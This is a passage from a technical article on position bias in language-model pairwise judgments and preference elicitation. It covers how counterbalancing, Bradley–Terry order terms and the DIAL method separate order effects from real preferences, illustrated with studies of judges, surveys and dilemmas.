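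At temperature 0, the model picked the same slot at least 98% of the time in all twelve combinations of model and color tier, which looked like indifference between the colors. Yin and colleagues then collected 600 answers for each combination at temperature 1 and found a statistically significant preference in eight of the twelve. In those eight, the model chose the preferred color in 54% to 65% of calls. The published p-values appear to come from a one-sided test, although nothing determined in advance which color should win. Doubling them leaves seven significant combinations, still far more than the one or so expected by chance.

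These shares understate the preferences, because pooling the orders pulls the result toward 50% when b is large. When Claude 3 Haiku chose between Black and Hot Pink, for example, it picked Black in 61% of the calls and the first slot in 15%. These figures imply a d of roughly 1.1 and a b of roughly −2.1. Without the order effect, Haiku would pick Black about three quarters of the time. With the order effect, at temperature 0, it would pick Hot Pink whenever Hot Pink came second.

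For the résumés, five of the twelve pairs showed a significant preference. Llama 3 8B had the largest, choosing one third-tier résumé in 66% of the calls. Claude 3 Haiku showed no significant preference, but it picked the second slot in 89% to 100% of calls in the lower three tiers, and such one-sided answers provide little information about d. Failing to find a preference is therefore weak evidence of indifference. With d = 0.5 and b = 2, the pooled share differs from 50% by two standard errors after about 80 calls in each order, but with b = 5 this takes about 1,250.

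These results rule out indifference as a general explanation of reversals. They don't show how often reversals hide a preference in ordinary use, because the sample is small and consists of near-ties that the researchers picked. The number of "fragile" pairs also depends on how many answers the researchers collect. Two different options are rarely worth exactly the same, so with enough answers the model would show some preference on almost every pair. The results are still consistent with a weaker form of Mazeika and colleagues' view, in which the model has no *strong* preference on the pairs where it reverses. How strong a preference must be to rule out indifference depends on what the researchers want to use the answer for.

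### Reversals on close pairs

Both readings predict that reversals should be most common when the options are close in value, as Shi and colleagues found when they compared quality gaps. *Positional Bias in Binary Question Answering* (Labruna, Gallo and Da San Martino, 2025) varied the difficulty directly, using 7,609 questions in Italian, each with a correct answer and a plausible wrong one. The models answered once with a passage containing the correct answer and once without the passage. In a third version, both answers were nonsense.

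They also used two sets of texts that people had compared. One, from the WebGPT project, contains pairs of answers with different human ratings. The other, Winning Arguments, contains 807 pairs of replies from a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their minds. One reply in each pair had succeeded. The models saw the replies without the original post.

The table shows how many percentage points more often each model picked the correct or preferred answer when it came first than when it came second. A negative number means the model picked that answer more often when it came second. Neither of the nonsense answers is correct, so the researchers treated one as the target.

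| Model | With passage | Without passage | Nonsense answers | WebGPT | Winning Arguments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | +9 | +37 | +54 | +47 | −35 |
| Gemma 3 12B | +1 | +3 | −18 | +17 | −52 |
| Gemini 1.5 | +2 | +15 | +35 | +30 | −49 |
| Gemini 2 | +2 | −7 | −27 | −5 | −30 |
| Phi-4 14B | +1 | −12 | +42 | +28 | −64 |

With the passage available, order had little effect except on Llama. With the nonsense answers, which come closest to a true tie, order shifted every model's choices by at least 18 points. Labruna and colleagues describe the growth of this effect as exponential, but three levels of difficulty are too few to establish the shape of the curve. Some models also gave many unusable replies. Llama gave no valid answer to about a quarter of the nonsense questions, so part of the pattern may reflect which questions it answered.

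A large order effect can occur with or without a useful preference. In Winning Arguments, Phi-4 picked the successful reply 50% of the time on average over both orders, which is chance. Gemini 2 picked it 62% of the time despite its strong lean toward the second slot. Labruna and colleagues suggest that models may have learned from online discussions that the better argument often comes later, as a rebuttal. In that case, the models would be using order as a poor clue to quality rather than to break ties.

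Brocai and Becker (2026), in *Pair Difficulty Matters*, measured closeness with human ratings instead of the judges' own verdicts. Six models compared 200 school texts from the CLEAR collection by how easy they were to understand, and teachers had already made the same kind of comparison. The table gives reversal rates for the quarter of pairs whose teacher scores were closest and the quarter whose scores were furthest apart. The last column gives the correlation between the ranking from each judge's verdicts and the teachers' ranking.

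| Judge | Reversed on closest pairs | Reversed on furthest pairs | Correlation with teachers' ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 nano | 28% | 10% | 0.69 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 34% | 4% | 0.83 |
| Ministral 3 3B | 30% | 8% | 0.76 |
| Ministral 3 14B | 27% | 3% | 0.79 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 91% | 54% | 0.68 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 43% | 4% | 0.83 |

Brocai and Becker read a reversal on a close pair as a sign that the texts are too close to call. Their data also show that these ties cannot all be strict indifference. If a judge is indifferent between A and B and between B and C, it should also be indifferent between A and C. But in 27% of the groups of three texts in CLEAR, Gemma 3 4B reversed on two of the pairs and consistently picked a winner in the third. The other judges did so in 4% to 10% of the groups. The car example is similar, since GPT-4o could "tie" the car with both $2,900 and $3,100 while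 always preferring more money to less.

If a judge's verdict reverses when the two options are swapped, exactly one of its two verdicts matches the answer key, whether or not it has a hidden preference. Comparing the verdicts with the key therefore can't show whether such a preference exists.

### What such reversals cost a ranking

Brocai and Becker argue that people worry too much about reversals on close pairs when the goal is to rank many texts. In the Bradley–Terry model, flipping a verdict changes its log-likelihood by |Δ|, where Δ is the difference between the two texts' scores. When Δ is 0.2, the better text should win 55% of the time, so a win for the other text is unsurprising and changes the log-likelihood by only 0.2. When Δ is 4, the better text should win 98% of the time, and a wrong verdict shifts the scores much more.

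A test of the argument used simulated judges that all agreed with human verdicts on 60% of pairs but erred on different pairs. The rankings became less accurate as the errors moved from close pairs to distant ones.

The real judges behaved similarly. Gemma 3 4B reversed on 78% of all CLEAR pairs and GPT-5.4 nano on only 22%, yet their rankings were about equally accurate. Brocai and Becker repeated the test on 200 student essays, for a total of twelve combinations of judge and collection. Across these, ranking accuracy correlated strongly with consistency on the most distant pairs (0.90) but not with consistency on the closest pairs (0.25, not statistically significant). Twelve results from six small judges can't rule out a moderate correlation for the closest pairs, but they show that a judge's overall reversal rate is a poor guide to how good its rankings are.

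The argument depends on showing both orders, or at least randomizing the order. If a developer always puts a new model's answer first, b favors the new model in every comparison, and adding more pairs doesn't average out the error.

Close pairs also matter more for some purposes than for a ranking of 200 texts. Brocai and Becker concede that such pairs matter for leaderboards of top models that perform almost equally well. A correct ranking of the other 50 models is little help in deciding which of the best two to use. Close pairs also matter to an employer who asks a model to choose between two finalists, since only one verdict counts and the finalists are likely to be close.

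Preference studies depend on close pairs even more. To save calls, Mazeika and colleagues choose new comparisons partly by looking for outcomes with similar estimated utilities. Some of their results are points of indifference, such as the future payment that a model values as much as $1,000 today. Choices between $1,000 now and $30,000 in a month give almost no information about where that point lies. The informative choices are near the point where the model switches, where even a small b can determine the answer.

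## What averaging over both orders removes and what it leaves

The usual remedy for position bias is counterbalancing, which means showing each pair equally often in both orders and pooling the answers. This stops the bias from favoring either option, but it does not recover how strongly the model would prefer an option if order had no effect. When the order effect is large, pooled answers understate preferences, and they shrink small preferences by a larger factor than large ones.

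### Four procedures

Take the earlier pair with a value gap (d) of 1 and an order effect (b) of 2, where the model picks X 95% of the time when X is first and 27% when X is second, instead of 73% in both slots. Researchers handle such a pair in four main ways:

| Procedure | Minimum calls per pair | Result for this pair | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| One random order | 1 | 95% or 27% for X, depending on the draw | There are many pairs, and order is unrelated to content |
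| Both orders, averaged | 2 | 61% for X | Only the direction of the preference matters, or b is small |
| Both orders, disagreements counted as ties | 2 | X wins 26%, tie 71%, Y wins 3% | A reversal means the options are about equal |
| A fitted model with an order term | 1, if orders vary suitably | 73% for X | One set of scores and one b describe all the choices |

With one random order per pair, a fixed number of calls covers twice as many pairs as asking in both orders. The errors tend to cancel over many pairs, but the random draw adds noise to the result for any single pair. Suppose we ask about one pair repeatedly, and let p₁ and p₂ be X's chances of being chosen in the two orders, with average p̄. If we draw the order afresh for each call, the variance per call is p̄(1 − p̄). If exactly half the calls use each order, it falls to p̄(1 − p̄) − (p₁ − p₂)²/4. In the example, the two variances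 are 0.238 and 0.121, so random ordering needs about twice as many calls for the same precision.

Random draws can also leave the orders unbalanced by chance. Liu and colleagues give a case with b = 1 in which the better answer comes first in only 40% of comparisons. A fit that ignores position then estimates the judge's sensitivity, meaning how strongly its verdicts respond to differences in quality, at only 53% of its true value, compared with about 80% under perfect balance. With 100 randomly ordered pairs, a split of 40 to 60 or worse, in either direction, happens about 6% of the time. Equal totals for the two slots do not prevent this problem, because the orders have to be balanced within each pair.

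Counting disagreements between the two orders as ties often gives the same score as averaging. If a tie is worth half a win to each option, it counts the same as one win in two calls. The result differs only if researchers drop the ties or read them as evidence that the options are equal.

Dropping the inconsistent cases exaggerates the preference. If the two calls are independent, the log-odds of "X twice" against "Y twice" are (d + b) + (d − b) = 2d, where d is the preference for X and b is the order effect. The order effect cancels, but the preference doubles. With d = 1, X wins 88% of the consistent cases instead of 73%. Halving the log-odds would recover d, provided that all the cases have about the same d and b.

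Treating reversals as ties has a different problem. Zhang and colleagues prove that forced choices cannot be used to determine how often a model regards two options as tied. A 60–40 split between X and Y is compatible with no ties, or with ties in 50% of cases, a preference for X in 30% and a preference for Y in 20%. *Extended Bradley-Terry models* (2010), a set of slides on statistical software, describes the half-win rule as a crude approximation to models that treat ties as a separate outcome. Those models need a prompt that permits ties, but this need not interfere with measuring b, because the tie term in Zhang and colleagues' model cancels out of the odds of X against Y.

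### How averaging shrinks a preference

With equal numbers of calls in each order, X's expected share is

p̄ = [σ(d + b) + σ(d − b)]/2

If we turn this share back into log-odds as though order had no effect, we get an apparent gap d′. Some algebra gives

d′ = d − ln[(1 + eᵈ cosh b)/(eᵈ + cosh b)], with cosh b = (eᵇ + e⁻ᵇ)/2

When d is positive and b is not zero, the fraction in the brackets lies between 1 and eᵈ, so d′ lies between 0 and d. Averaging therefore keeps the direction of the preference but weakens it. When d is zero, the share is exactly 50%. These are the results for b = 2:

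| d | X's share without an order effect | X's pooled share | Apparent gap d′ | d′ as a share of d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 62% | 55% | 0.21 | 43% |
| 1 | 73% | 61% | 0.45 | 45% |
| 2 | 88% | 74% | 1.05 | 53% |
| 3 | 95% | 86% | 1.83 | 61% |
| 5 | 99% | 98% | 3.70 | 74% |

As the gap shrinks, the last column approaches 1 − tanh²(b/2), which is 94% for b = 0.5, 79% for b = 1, 42% for b = 2 and 7% for b = 4. For large gaps, the amount lost levels off at ln(cosh b), which is 1.33 when b = 2.

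The gaps shrink by different factors, so a gap that is really three times as large as another appears 4.1 times as large (1.83 against 0.45). This matters whenever a study compares the sizes of preferences. Shrinking every gap by the same factor would do little harm in a preference study, because utilities have no natural unit.

After averaging, the gaps between options also no longer add up. Suppose a model prefers X to Y by 1 and Y to Z by 2, and therefore X to Z by 3. The averaged choices make the first two gaps appear to be 0.45 and 1.05, which add up to 1.50, but the third appears to be 1.83, so no set of scores for X, Y and Z fits all three exactly. Cai and colleagues prove that this happens for almost any three scores when b is not zero, though they note that the best-fitting scores may still be a good approximation.

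Averaging the log-odds avoids the problem and needs no extra calls. In the first example, the log-odds are 3 and −1, which average to 1, the true gap. But this works only if the shares in both orders are known well enough, and a share of 0% or 100% has infinite log-odds.

This distortion can affect the utilities that Mazeika and colleagues fit to pooled counts. In their model, a larger variance for an outcome also pulls predicted shares toward 50%, so position bias could make a model's utilities look closer together or more variable than they are. Mazeika and colleagues report that order effects are rare in larger models, which limits the distortion, but the remaining effects occur mostly in pairs with small utility gaps.

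### Shrinkage in real judges

Liu and colleagues checked the small-gap formula on 18 judges that had compared answers to 990 questions. They estimated each judge's order effect on one set of questions, then measured its sensitivity to quality on another set, with and without that order effect in the statistical model. For the 15 judges with a usable ratio, the loss of sensitivity closely followed 1 − tanh²(b/2), with a correlation of 0.99 between the logarithms of the observed and predicted ratios. Llama 4 Scout's measured sensitivity, for example, rose from 0.36 to 0.67 when the statistical model included position.

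In the same study, averaging the two orders preserved 93% of the median judge's position-adjusted sensitivity, but 71% of Gemma 3n E4B's and only 54% of Llama 4 Scout's. Averaging did little harm for most of these judges, but it made the strongly biased ones look much less discerning. Someone who discards judges with low sensitivity could therefore discard the wrong ones.

The close match suggests that the logistic formula describes these judges well, but it doesn't independently confirm the adjusted sensitivities, because they come from the same formula.

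The order term also improved predictions on four datasets, reducing log loss (a measure of prediction error) on new verdicts by 14–23%. Much of this gain is unsurprising, since a judge that favors the first slot is easier to predict when the order is known. Predicting human votes is a harder test, and on MT-Bench the order term reduced log loss for those votes by only about 1.5%. It also changed the top-ranked model from Claude-v1 to GPT-4, which was first in the human ranking too.

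### The Bradley–Terry model with an order term

Davidson and Beaver's 1977 extension of the Bradley–Terry model treats the first slot like home advantage in sports. Give each item i a strength πᵢ, and let γ be the factor by which being first multiplies it. Item i, shown first, then beats item j with probability γπᵢ/(γπᵢ + πⱼ). With s = ln π and b = ln γ, the log-odds that i wins are

- sᵢ − sⱼ + b when i is first
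- sᵢ − sⱼ − b when i is second

This is the d-and-b model, except that the gap for each pair is now the difference between two scores. Every comparison that involves X helps to estimate X's score, so a study doesn't have to compare every possible pair. Standard software can fit the model. *Bradley-Terry Models in R* (2025) documents a package that includes the order effect.

DIAL, which Cai and colleagues introduced in September 2026, gives each judge its own scores and its own b. It uses a limited number of human votes to adjust the scores toward human preferences. Cai and colleagues also show that the data can separate b from the scores if and only if the comparisons connect all the items and contain at least one loop around which the order effects do not cancel.

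A pair shown in both orders is the shortest loop. In the first example, X's log-odds are 3 when X is first and −1 when it is second. The scores are the same in both orders, so the difference of 4 must be 2b.

A loop of three items works without swapping anything. Let the scores of X, Y and Z be 1, 0 and −1, with b = 2, and show the pairs in these orders:

| First | Second | Log-odds for the first item |
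|---|---|---|
| X | Y | 1 − 0 + 2 = 3 |
| Y | Z | 0 − (−1) + 2 = 3 |
| Z | X | −1 − 1 + 2 = 0 |

Adding the three log-odds cancels every score and leaves 3b = 6. If X came before Z in the last comparison, the log-odds for X would be 4. We would then subtract 4 instead of adding 0, which gives 3 + 3 − 4 = 2, or b. Any loop of three items therefore identifies b, whichever item comes first in each pair.

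Some common designs fail this condition. In one, the developer from the earlier example always puts a new model's answer first and an older model's second. Adding 1 to the score of every new model and subtracting 1 from b leaves every prediction unchanged, so the developer cannot tell from the data whether the new models are better or the first slot is favored. A study that compares many models with a single baseline, each in one fixed order, also fails because its comparisons form no loops.

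The three-item loop relies on preferences that follow a single scale. If a model with no position bias preferred X to Y, Y to Z, and Z to X, each by 1, the fit would give three equal scores and an order effect of 1 with the orders in the table. Swapping a pair separates order from preference without this assumption, so swapping at least some pairs is worthwhile even in a study that mostly uses one order.

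### DIAL's tests on 21 judges

Cai and colleagues collected over 410,000 judgments from 18 open-weight and three commercial models. The models compared each pair of answers in both orders. The answers came from Chatbot Arena, MT-Bench and PandaLM, which all include human votes. The fitted order effects varied widely in size and direction, and broadly matched how often each model reversed its choice when the order changed.

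The researchers had judgments in both orders, so they could create unbalanced data by deleting some. They took the five judges that reversed most often on Chatbot Arena, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and Mistral Small 3.2, and kept only 5% of the swapped copies. They then tested how well the resulting scores predicted human votes not used in the fit. A simple fit that ignored both order and the judge's identity did much worse than on balanced data, while DIAL remained stable.

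The next test added eight artificial judges that picked the first answer 90% of the time regardless of content. The simple fit got even worse, and so did a version of DIAL without the order term, but the full version remained stable on all three collections. This test favors DIAL because the artificial judges have exactly the constant bias that its order term describes, so the results from real judges under one-sided order are better evidence.

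The main analysis left out ties, which made up about 7% of the judgments on Chatbot Arena and MT-Bench and 11% on PandaLM. Counting ties as half wins led to the same qualitative conclusions.

These data also differ from a typical preference study in where the variation in verdicts can come from. On Chatbot Arena, each judge compared a given pair of models about 76 times on average, mostly on different questions, so its verdicts could vary even if it always gave the same answer to the same prompt. In a preference study, the options are usually fixed texts, such as "You receive a car", so variation has to come from sampling or from rewording the prompt.

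### Near-deterministic answers

If a model picks the first slot in all ten calls in each order, X's share is 100% when X is first and 0% when X is second. A larger order effect always fits these answers better, so the estimate grows without limit. Statisticians call this separation. The same thing happens to an option's score when the option wins every comparison. DIAL's identification condition cannot prevent it, because the condition concerns what could be determined from exact probabilities, not from a finite number of answers.

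The usual remedy is a penalty, proposed by the statistician David Firth in 1993, that keeps the estimates finite. For a single pair, it amounts to adding half an answer of each kind to the counts in each order. Ten answers to none become 10.5 to 0.5, which gives b = ln 21, or about 3.0. With 100 equally one-sided calls in each order, b would be 5.3. Because the estimate of b depends on the number of calls, it is best read as a rough lower limit. The estimate of d is zero in both cases, but only because the answers contain no information about d.

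Liu and colleagues used a version of this penalty for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B, the judge that nearly always chose the first response. They obtained a finite order effect but estimated the judge's sensitivity to quality as zero. They had to exclude this judge and two others with very strong first-slot biases from their test of the shrinkage formula.

When a provider discloses token probabilities, they can reveal a preference that sampled answers would miss. Suppose the model chooses X with probability 99.99% when X is first and 0.1% when X is second. The log-odds are 9.2 and −6.9. Their average gives a preference of about 1.2 for X, and half their difference gives an order effect of about 8.1. In a hundred sampled answers for each order, the model would most likely pick the first option every time.

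### Order effects that differ between pairs

DIAL assumes that each judge has the same b for every pair. Cai and colleagues tested this assumption in simulations by letting b vary randomly between pairs. As its standard deviation rose from 0 to 1, the rank correlation between the estimated and true scores fell from 0.98 to 0.93. A fit that ignored order did worse at every level of variation.

But in these simulations the variation was unrelated to the options' content. In real models, b can depend on how good the options are, as it did with the paint colors and résumés. In that case, if a study shows each pair in only one order, fitting a single order term leaves part of the bias in the estimated preferences.

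Showing every pair in both orders protects the direction of each preference, even if every pair has a different b. It does not protect comparisons between pairs. Suppose X and Y each compete against the same baseline:

| Option | Gap over baseline (d) | Order effect (b) | Pooled share against baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 3 | 4 | 63% |
| Y | 1 | 0.5 | 72% |

X is the stronger option, but Y has the higher pooled win rate, so ranking by pooled win rate would put them in the wrong order. Averaging the log-odds for each pair would give the correct values, 3 and 1, if the study had enough answers to estimate those log-odds. With fewer answers, researchers can estimate a separate b for each topic or type of option instead of a single b for the whole study.

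### Labels that stay with an option

Counterbalancing removes letter effects along with slot effects only if the letters stay with the slots. If the labels stay with the options instead, so that X is "Plan A" and Y is "Plan B" in both orders, and these names shift the log-odds by 0.5 toward X, the average over both orders includes that 0.5. A model with no preference between the plans themselves would then seem to favor X, choosing it about 62% of the time if b is zero.

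Collecting more comparisons of the same kind cannot separate an item's score from the effect of a feature that stays attached to the item, such as its length. Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) prove this in *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* In a Bradley–Terry model with a free score for each item, we can raise the scores of all items with the feature and lower the feature's effect by the same amount without changing any prediction. They also checked 48 sets of comparisons by real judges, in which some answers contained extra elaboration. Every possible value for the effect of elaboration fitted the data equally well, even with 26 times as many comparisons. We can estimate the effect of position because position can change while the pair stays the same.

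The solution is to vary the feature too. Xu and colleagues included each answer both with and without the elaboration, which let them separate the effect of elaboration from that of quality. In a preference study, X should be labelled "Plan A" in half of the prompts and "Plan B" in the other half, with both orders for each label. Wording should also be varied, because if one outcome has a vivid description and the other a dry one, swapping their order will not remove the influence of the description.

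### The number of calls

With one call in each order, X's share can only be 0%, 50% or 100%. When d = 1 and b = 2, it is 50% in 71% of cases, even though the model favors X. The expected pooled share is 61%, and it takes about 20 calls in each order for that to be two standard errors above 50%. Without an order effect, eight calls in each order would be enough.

Repeating a prompt makes the estimate for that prompt more precise, but gives little information about other wordings. Answers to related prompts also tend to share errors. In simulations by Liu and colleagues, intervals that should have contained the true value 95% of the time did so only 83–84% of the time when the calculation treated all judgments of the same prompt as independent. Intervals that allowed for the dependence did so close to 95% of the time.

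### A minimal procedure for a preference study

1. Show every pair in both orders, with the same number of calls and the same wording in each. If the options have names, swap the names separately.
2. Sample at temperature 1, or use token probabilities if they are available. For an order effect of 2, plan on about 20 calls in each order to detect a gap of 1, and about 80 for a gap of 0.5.
3. Record the slot and label of every answer. A table that lists only the winning option cannot be used to estimate b.
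4. For each pair, add half an answer of each kind to the counts in each order, then calculate d and b from X's two log-odds. Report these along with the raw shares.
5. If the model picks the same slot every time in both orders, record the gap as not measured instead of treating the pair as a 50–50 preference.
6. To build a scale over many options, fit a Bradley–Terry model with an order term. Check whether b differs between topics, and fit separate values if it does.
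7. Estimate uncertainty by resampling whole pairs, with all their calls, and repeat some pairs with a different wording.

Testing 100 pairs with 20 calls in each order produces 4,000 one-letter answers. A study with thousands of pairs can save calls by showing most pairs in one randomly chosen order each and a random subset in both. The pairs shown in both orders give a direct estimate of b, which the fitted model can then apply to the other pairs if they are similar.

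## False preferences and false neutrality produced by position bias

Suppose a model always picks the first option, regardless of content. A researcher lists 500 outcomes and shows the model every pair once, always putting the outcome that is higher on the list first. The model then chooses the top outcome over all the others, the second outcome over all but the top one, and so on. Its choices form a complete ranking with no cycles, but the ranking only reproduces the order of the list.

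Testing the ranking on new choices would not expose the problem. The 499 comparisons between neighbors on the list are enough to determine the ranking, which correctly predicts the other 124,251 choices. If the list happens to run from mild outcomes to severe ones, the ranking may even look like a sensible set of values.

Stricter consistency tests do not detect position bias either. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) tests whether choices follow a single ranking by requiring every choice to agree with it at least half the time or, under a stricter standard, at least 90% of the time. If a master list sets the order within each pair, a model that always picks the first slot meets both standards, because its choices always agree with the list. A utility function can represent any such ranking, so saying that the model acts as if it maximizes one would be true but useless.

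A less extreme bias can be detected by comparing pairs at different distances on the list. If the model picks the first slot 90% of the time, it does so whether the two outcomes are neighbors or far apart. In a Bradley–Terry model of real preferences, value gaps add up, so if each item beats the one below it 90% of the time, it should beat the item two places down about 99% of the time. This difference disappears when the model picks the first slot every time.

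### Unequal numbers of first places

A smaller imbalance produces a weaker false preference. If an item comes first in 60% of its trials, a model that always picks the first slot will choose that item 60% of the time. Over 200 trials, this is nearly three standard errors above 50%, so the false preference would pass an ordinary significance test. More trials with the same imbalance would make it look more certain.

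More generally, if a model ignores the content and picks the first slot with probability q, an item that comes first in a share f of its trials wins a share of

½ + 2(f − ½)(q − ½)

If an item appears in the favored position in 60% of trials (f = 0.6), and the model picks that position 80% of the time regardless of which item is there (q = 0.8), the item wins 56% of the time. With random ordering, about half of all sets of 20 trials split the positions at least as unevenly as 60/40.

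Random order does make the error easier to notice. Suppose the model always picks the first slot, and each pair from a set of 50 items appears once in random order. The items' win rates would still range from roughly 34% to 66%, but about a quarter of all groups of three items would form cycles, because each pair's result is independently random. If the options in every pair instead followed the order of the master list, there would be no cycles. A lack of cycles is therefore weak evidence of a preference when the options were ordered by a list.

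*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) shows that the bias can also differ between topics. The benchmark randomized the order of the answers in every run. On two-option questions about arms control, a GPT model picked the first option in 38% of 6,704 answers. On questions about nuclear proliferation, it picked the first option in almost exactly half of 4,265 answers. If the cautious answer had always come first, a model with these biases and no preferences would have seemed to reject caution on arms control but not on proliferation.

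### Choices that changed with the order

Park, Schoenegger and Zhu (2023), in *Diminished Diversity-of-Thought in a Standard Large Language Model*, gave 14 psychology surveys to text-davinci-003, an early GPT-3.5 model. They ran each survey about 1,000 times at temperature 1. In six surveys, at least 99% of the runs gave the same answer to a central question, so they repeated those questions with the options reversed. These are five of the results:

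| Question | Original order | Reverse order |
|---|---|---|
| A kiss from a favorite movie star or $50 | 100% kiss | 100% kiss |
| A 1% chance of the kiss or a 1% chance of $50 | 100% kiss | 54% kiss |
| The model's own political orientation | over 99% conservative | over 99% liberal |
| Blame for a decision with a harmful side effect | 100% "a lot" | 94% "a lot" |
| Praise for a decision with a helpful side effect | over 99% "a lot" | 96% "none" |

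When the order of the options changed, six of the nine near-unanimous answers still appeared in at least 90% of runs. The other three did not, so a thousand identical answers to one prompt do not guarantee the same answer in another order.

When asked about its politics, the model almost always picked the last option. Either order alone would have supported a confident claim about its politics. Pooling both orders would have put the average near the middle of the scale, although the model called itself moderate in fewer than 1% of runs. The self-descriptions also predicted its other answers poorly. Even in runs where it called itself liberal, its answers to a survey of moral concerns were closer to those of human conservatives than human liberals.

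The 1% gamble shows that testing only one order can also produce false neutrality. When the cash came first, the model chose the kiss 54% of the time, which looks like near indifference. But when the kiss came first, the model chose it in all 520 runs. Adding half an answer of each kind to the counts gives a value gap (d) of about 3.6 in favor of the kiss and an order effect (b) of about 3.4. The 54% would then reflect a strong preference for the kiss, nearly canceled by an almost equally strong pull toward the first option. Both estimates are rough lower limits because the model's answers were unanimous in one of the two orders.

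### What the first slot was worth in a hotel study

Position bias can be extreme in recent studies too. In *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?*, Reusens, Goethals and colleagues (2026) had models choose between two hotel rooms on behalf of a user. The rooms differed in price and six features, such as the view and the cancellation policy. The researchers used 240 such choices to estimate how much a model would pay for each feature.

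Llama 3.2 3B always chose the first room, and the other small models (Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and a Claude Haiku model) had similar problems. Across these models, the researchers found a strong bias toward the first option, choices that the rooms' features barely explained, and estimates that implied a preference for higher prices. They excluded all four models because the estimates had no economic meaning. The false preferences would have been easy to spot if reported, since few people would believe that a traveler's assistant prefers higher prices.

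The three larger models produced sensible estimates, but position still affected their choices. The researchers' fit includes a constant for the second option, which is b with the sign reversed. Dividing it by the effect of price gives the value of the favored slot in Hong Kong dollars. The two figures in each cell come from the original order and the swapped one:

| Model | Order effect (b) | Favored slot | Value of that slot (HK$) |
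|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 1.98, 1.93 | First | 960, 660 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.42, 2.89 | First | 100, 150 |
| GPT-4o | −0.12, −0.83 | Second | 20, 130 |

The rooms cost between HK$1,600 and HK$3,200 a night. For Llama 3.3 70B, being listed first was worth more than a harbor view, which was worth HK$511 and HK$193 in the same fits. Gemini 3.1 Pro's order effect was larger in log-odds but much smaller in money, because the model was far more sensitive to price. GPT-4o's order effect was statistically significant only after the swap.

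Questions with an obvious answer cannot rule out position bias. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* compares three kinds of choice between financial options. Position decided none of the 1,260 comparisons in which one option had both a better return and less risk, 14% of those in which a higher return came with more risk, and 42% of those in which the two options had equal estimated utility. The small models in this study would have passed a screening test that used only the first kind of question, but only the other two kinds can reveal a model's attitude to risk.

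### Survey answers that average out to neutral

Randomizing the order removes these false preferences, but the result can look like neutrality. In *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) asked 43 models 25 multiple-choice questions from the US Census Bureau's American Community Survey and recorded the probability of each answer letter. With the answers in the survey's original order, how evenly a model spread its probability depended much more on the model than on the question. For example, a given model spread its probability about as evenly when asked a person's sex as when asked whether the person had given birth in the past year, although people's answers are split almost evenly on the first question and are mostly "no" on the second.

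All the models showed a marked bias involving the letter A, and models with up to a few billion parameters almost always gave the same letter. When the researchers averaged over the possible answer orders, the base models, which had no training in following instructions, spread their answers almost evenly across the options on every question. Instruction-tuned models' answers varied more but were not consistently closer to the census. GPT-4 came closest to the human data, yet its answers were nearer to uniform than to the census on 19 of the 25 questions.

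These results also offered a simpler explanation for earlier claims about whose opinions models represent. Santurkar and colleagues had found that base models were most aligned with people who were lower-income, politically moderate, and Protestant or Catholic. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues pointed out that these groups' own answers were the closest to uniform, so a model that answered at random would appear to share their views. When they randomized the order of the answer choices, the differences between models disappeared.

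Near-uniform averages do not show that a model has no opinion, because position bias can also produce them. If a model always answers "A" and every option is labeled "A" equally often, each option gets the same share. This could explain the results for the smallest models. The largest base models spread their probability fairly evenly even before averaging, so they are more likely to have no settled answer.

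Order still matters in newer survey experiments. *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026) reports that reversing the response scale shifted average answers by about 0.20 on a 0-to-1 scale, and that the models favored later options in every demographic group they imitated. That could turn an average of 0.6, slight agreement, into 0.4, slight disagreement. *Effects of Answer Format Variation on Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) found systematic order effects on opinion questions in every model it tested. On one measure, a 12-billion-parameter Gemma model matched human answers best when the first option was moved to the end, while an 8-billion-parameter Llama model matched them best in the original order.

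### How a position lock becomes a 50% reading

A position lock means that a model returns mostly the same letter for a pair in both orders, whatever the content. Three very different models can have almost the same pooled share:

| Model's behavior | X chosen when first | X chosen when second | Pooled share for X |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tosses a fair coin | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Always picks the first slot | 100% | 0% | 50% |
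| Prefers X (d = 1) with a large order effect (b = 5) | 99.8% | 1.8% | 51% |

When a model consistently answers "A" regardless of which option carries that label, Mazeika and colleagues interpret this as indifference. Pooling the two orders gives each option a 50% share whether or not that interpretation is right. Readers can see that the model always answered "A" only if a study also reports the shares for each order separately.

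In *When Counterbalancing Hides the Bias*, Won, Jang and Kim (2026) wrote 18 dilemmas that no law or rule settles, such as consistency against mercy and loyalty against fairness, and presented them in Korean to nine models. Each model answered every dilemma 40 times with a single letter, 20 times in each order. In one dilemma, Claude Opus 4.8 answered "B" all 40 times, so each side received exactly 50% of its choices. Claude Fable 5 changed its letter when the options moved and chose the same side 93% of the time.

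To summarize how firmly a model chooses, Won and colleagues used an extremity index. If P is the share of answers that favor one side of a dilemma, then

extremity = the average of 2 × |P − 0.5| over all dilemmas

The index is 1 if the model always takes the same side of each dilemma and 0 if every dilemma splits evenly. A dilemma counted as locked if the most common letter was the same in both orders, with no exact tie in either.

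| Model | Locked dilemmas (of 18) | Extremity | 1 − locked share |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 18 | 0.06 | 0.00 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 11 | 0.34 | 0.39 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 9 | 0.48 | 0.50 |
| GPT-5.4 | 4 | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 3 | 0.79 | 0.83 |
| Grok-3 | 2 | 0.79 | 0.89 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1 | 0.77 | 0.94 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1 | 0.80 | 0.94 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0 | 0.95 | 1.00 |

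DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 5 have the most locked dilemmas, and they also look the most neutral when judged by extremity alone. Across the nine models, the correlation between extremity and the share of locked dilemmas is −0.986.

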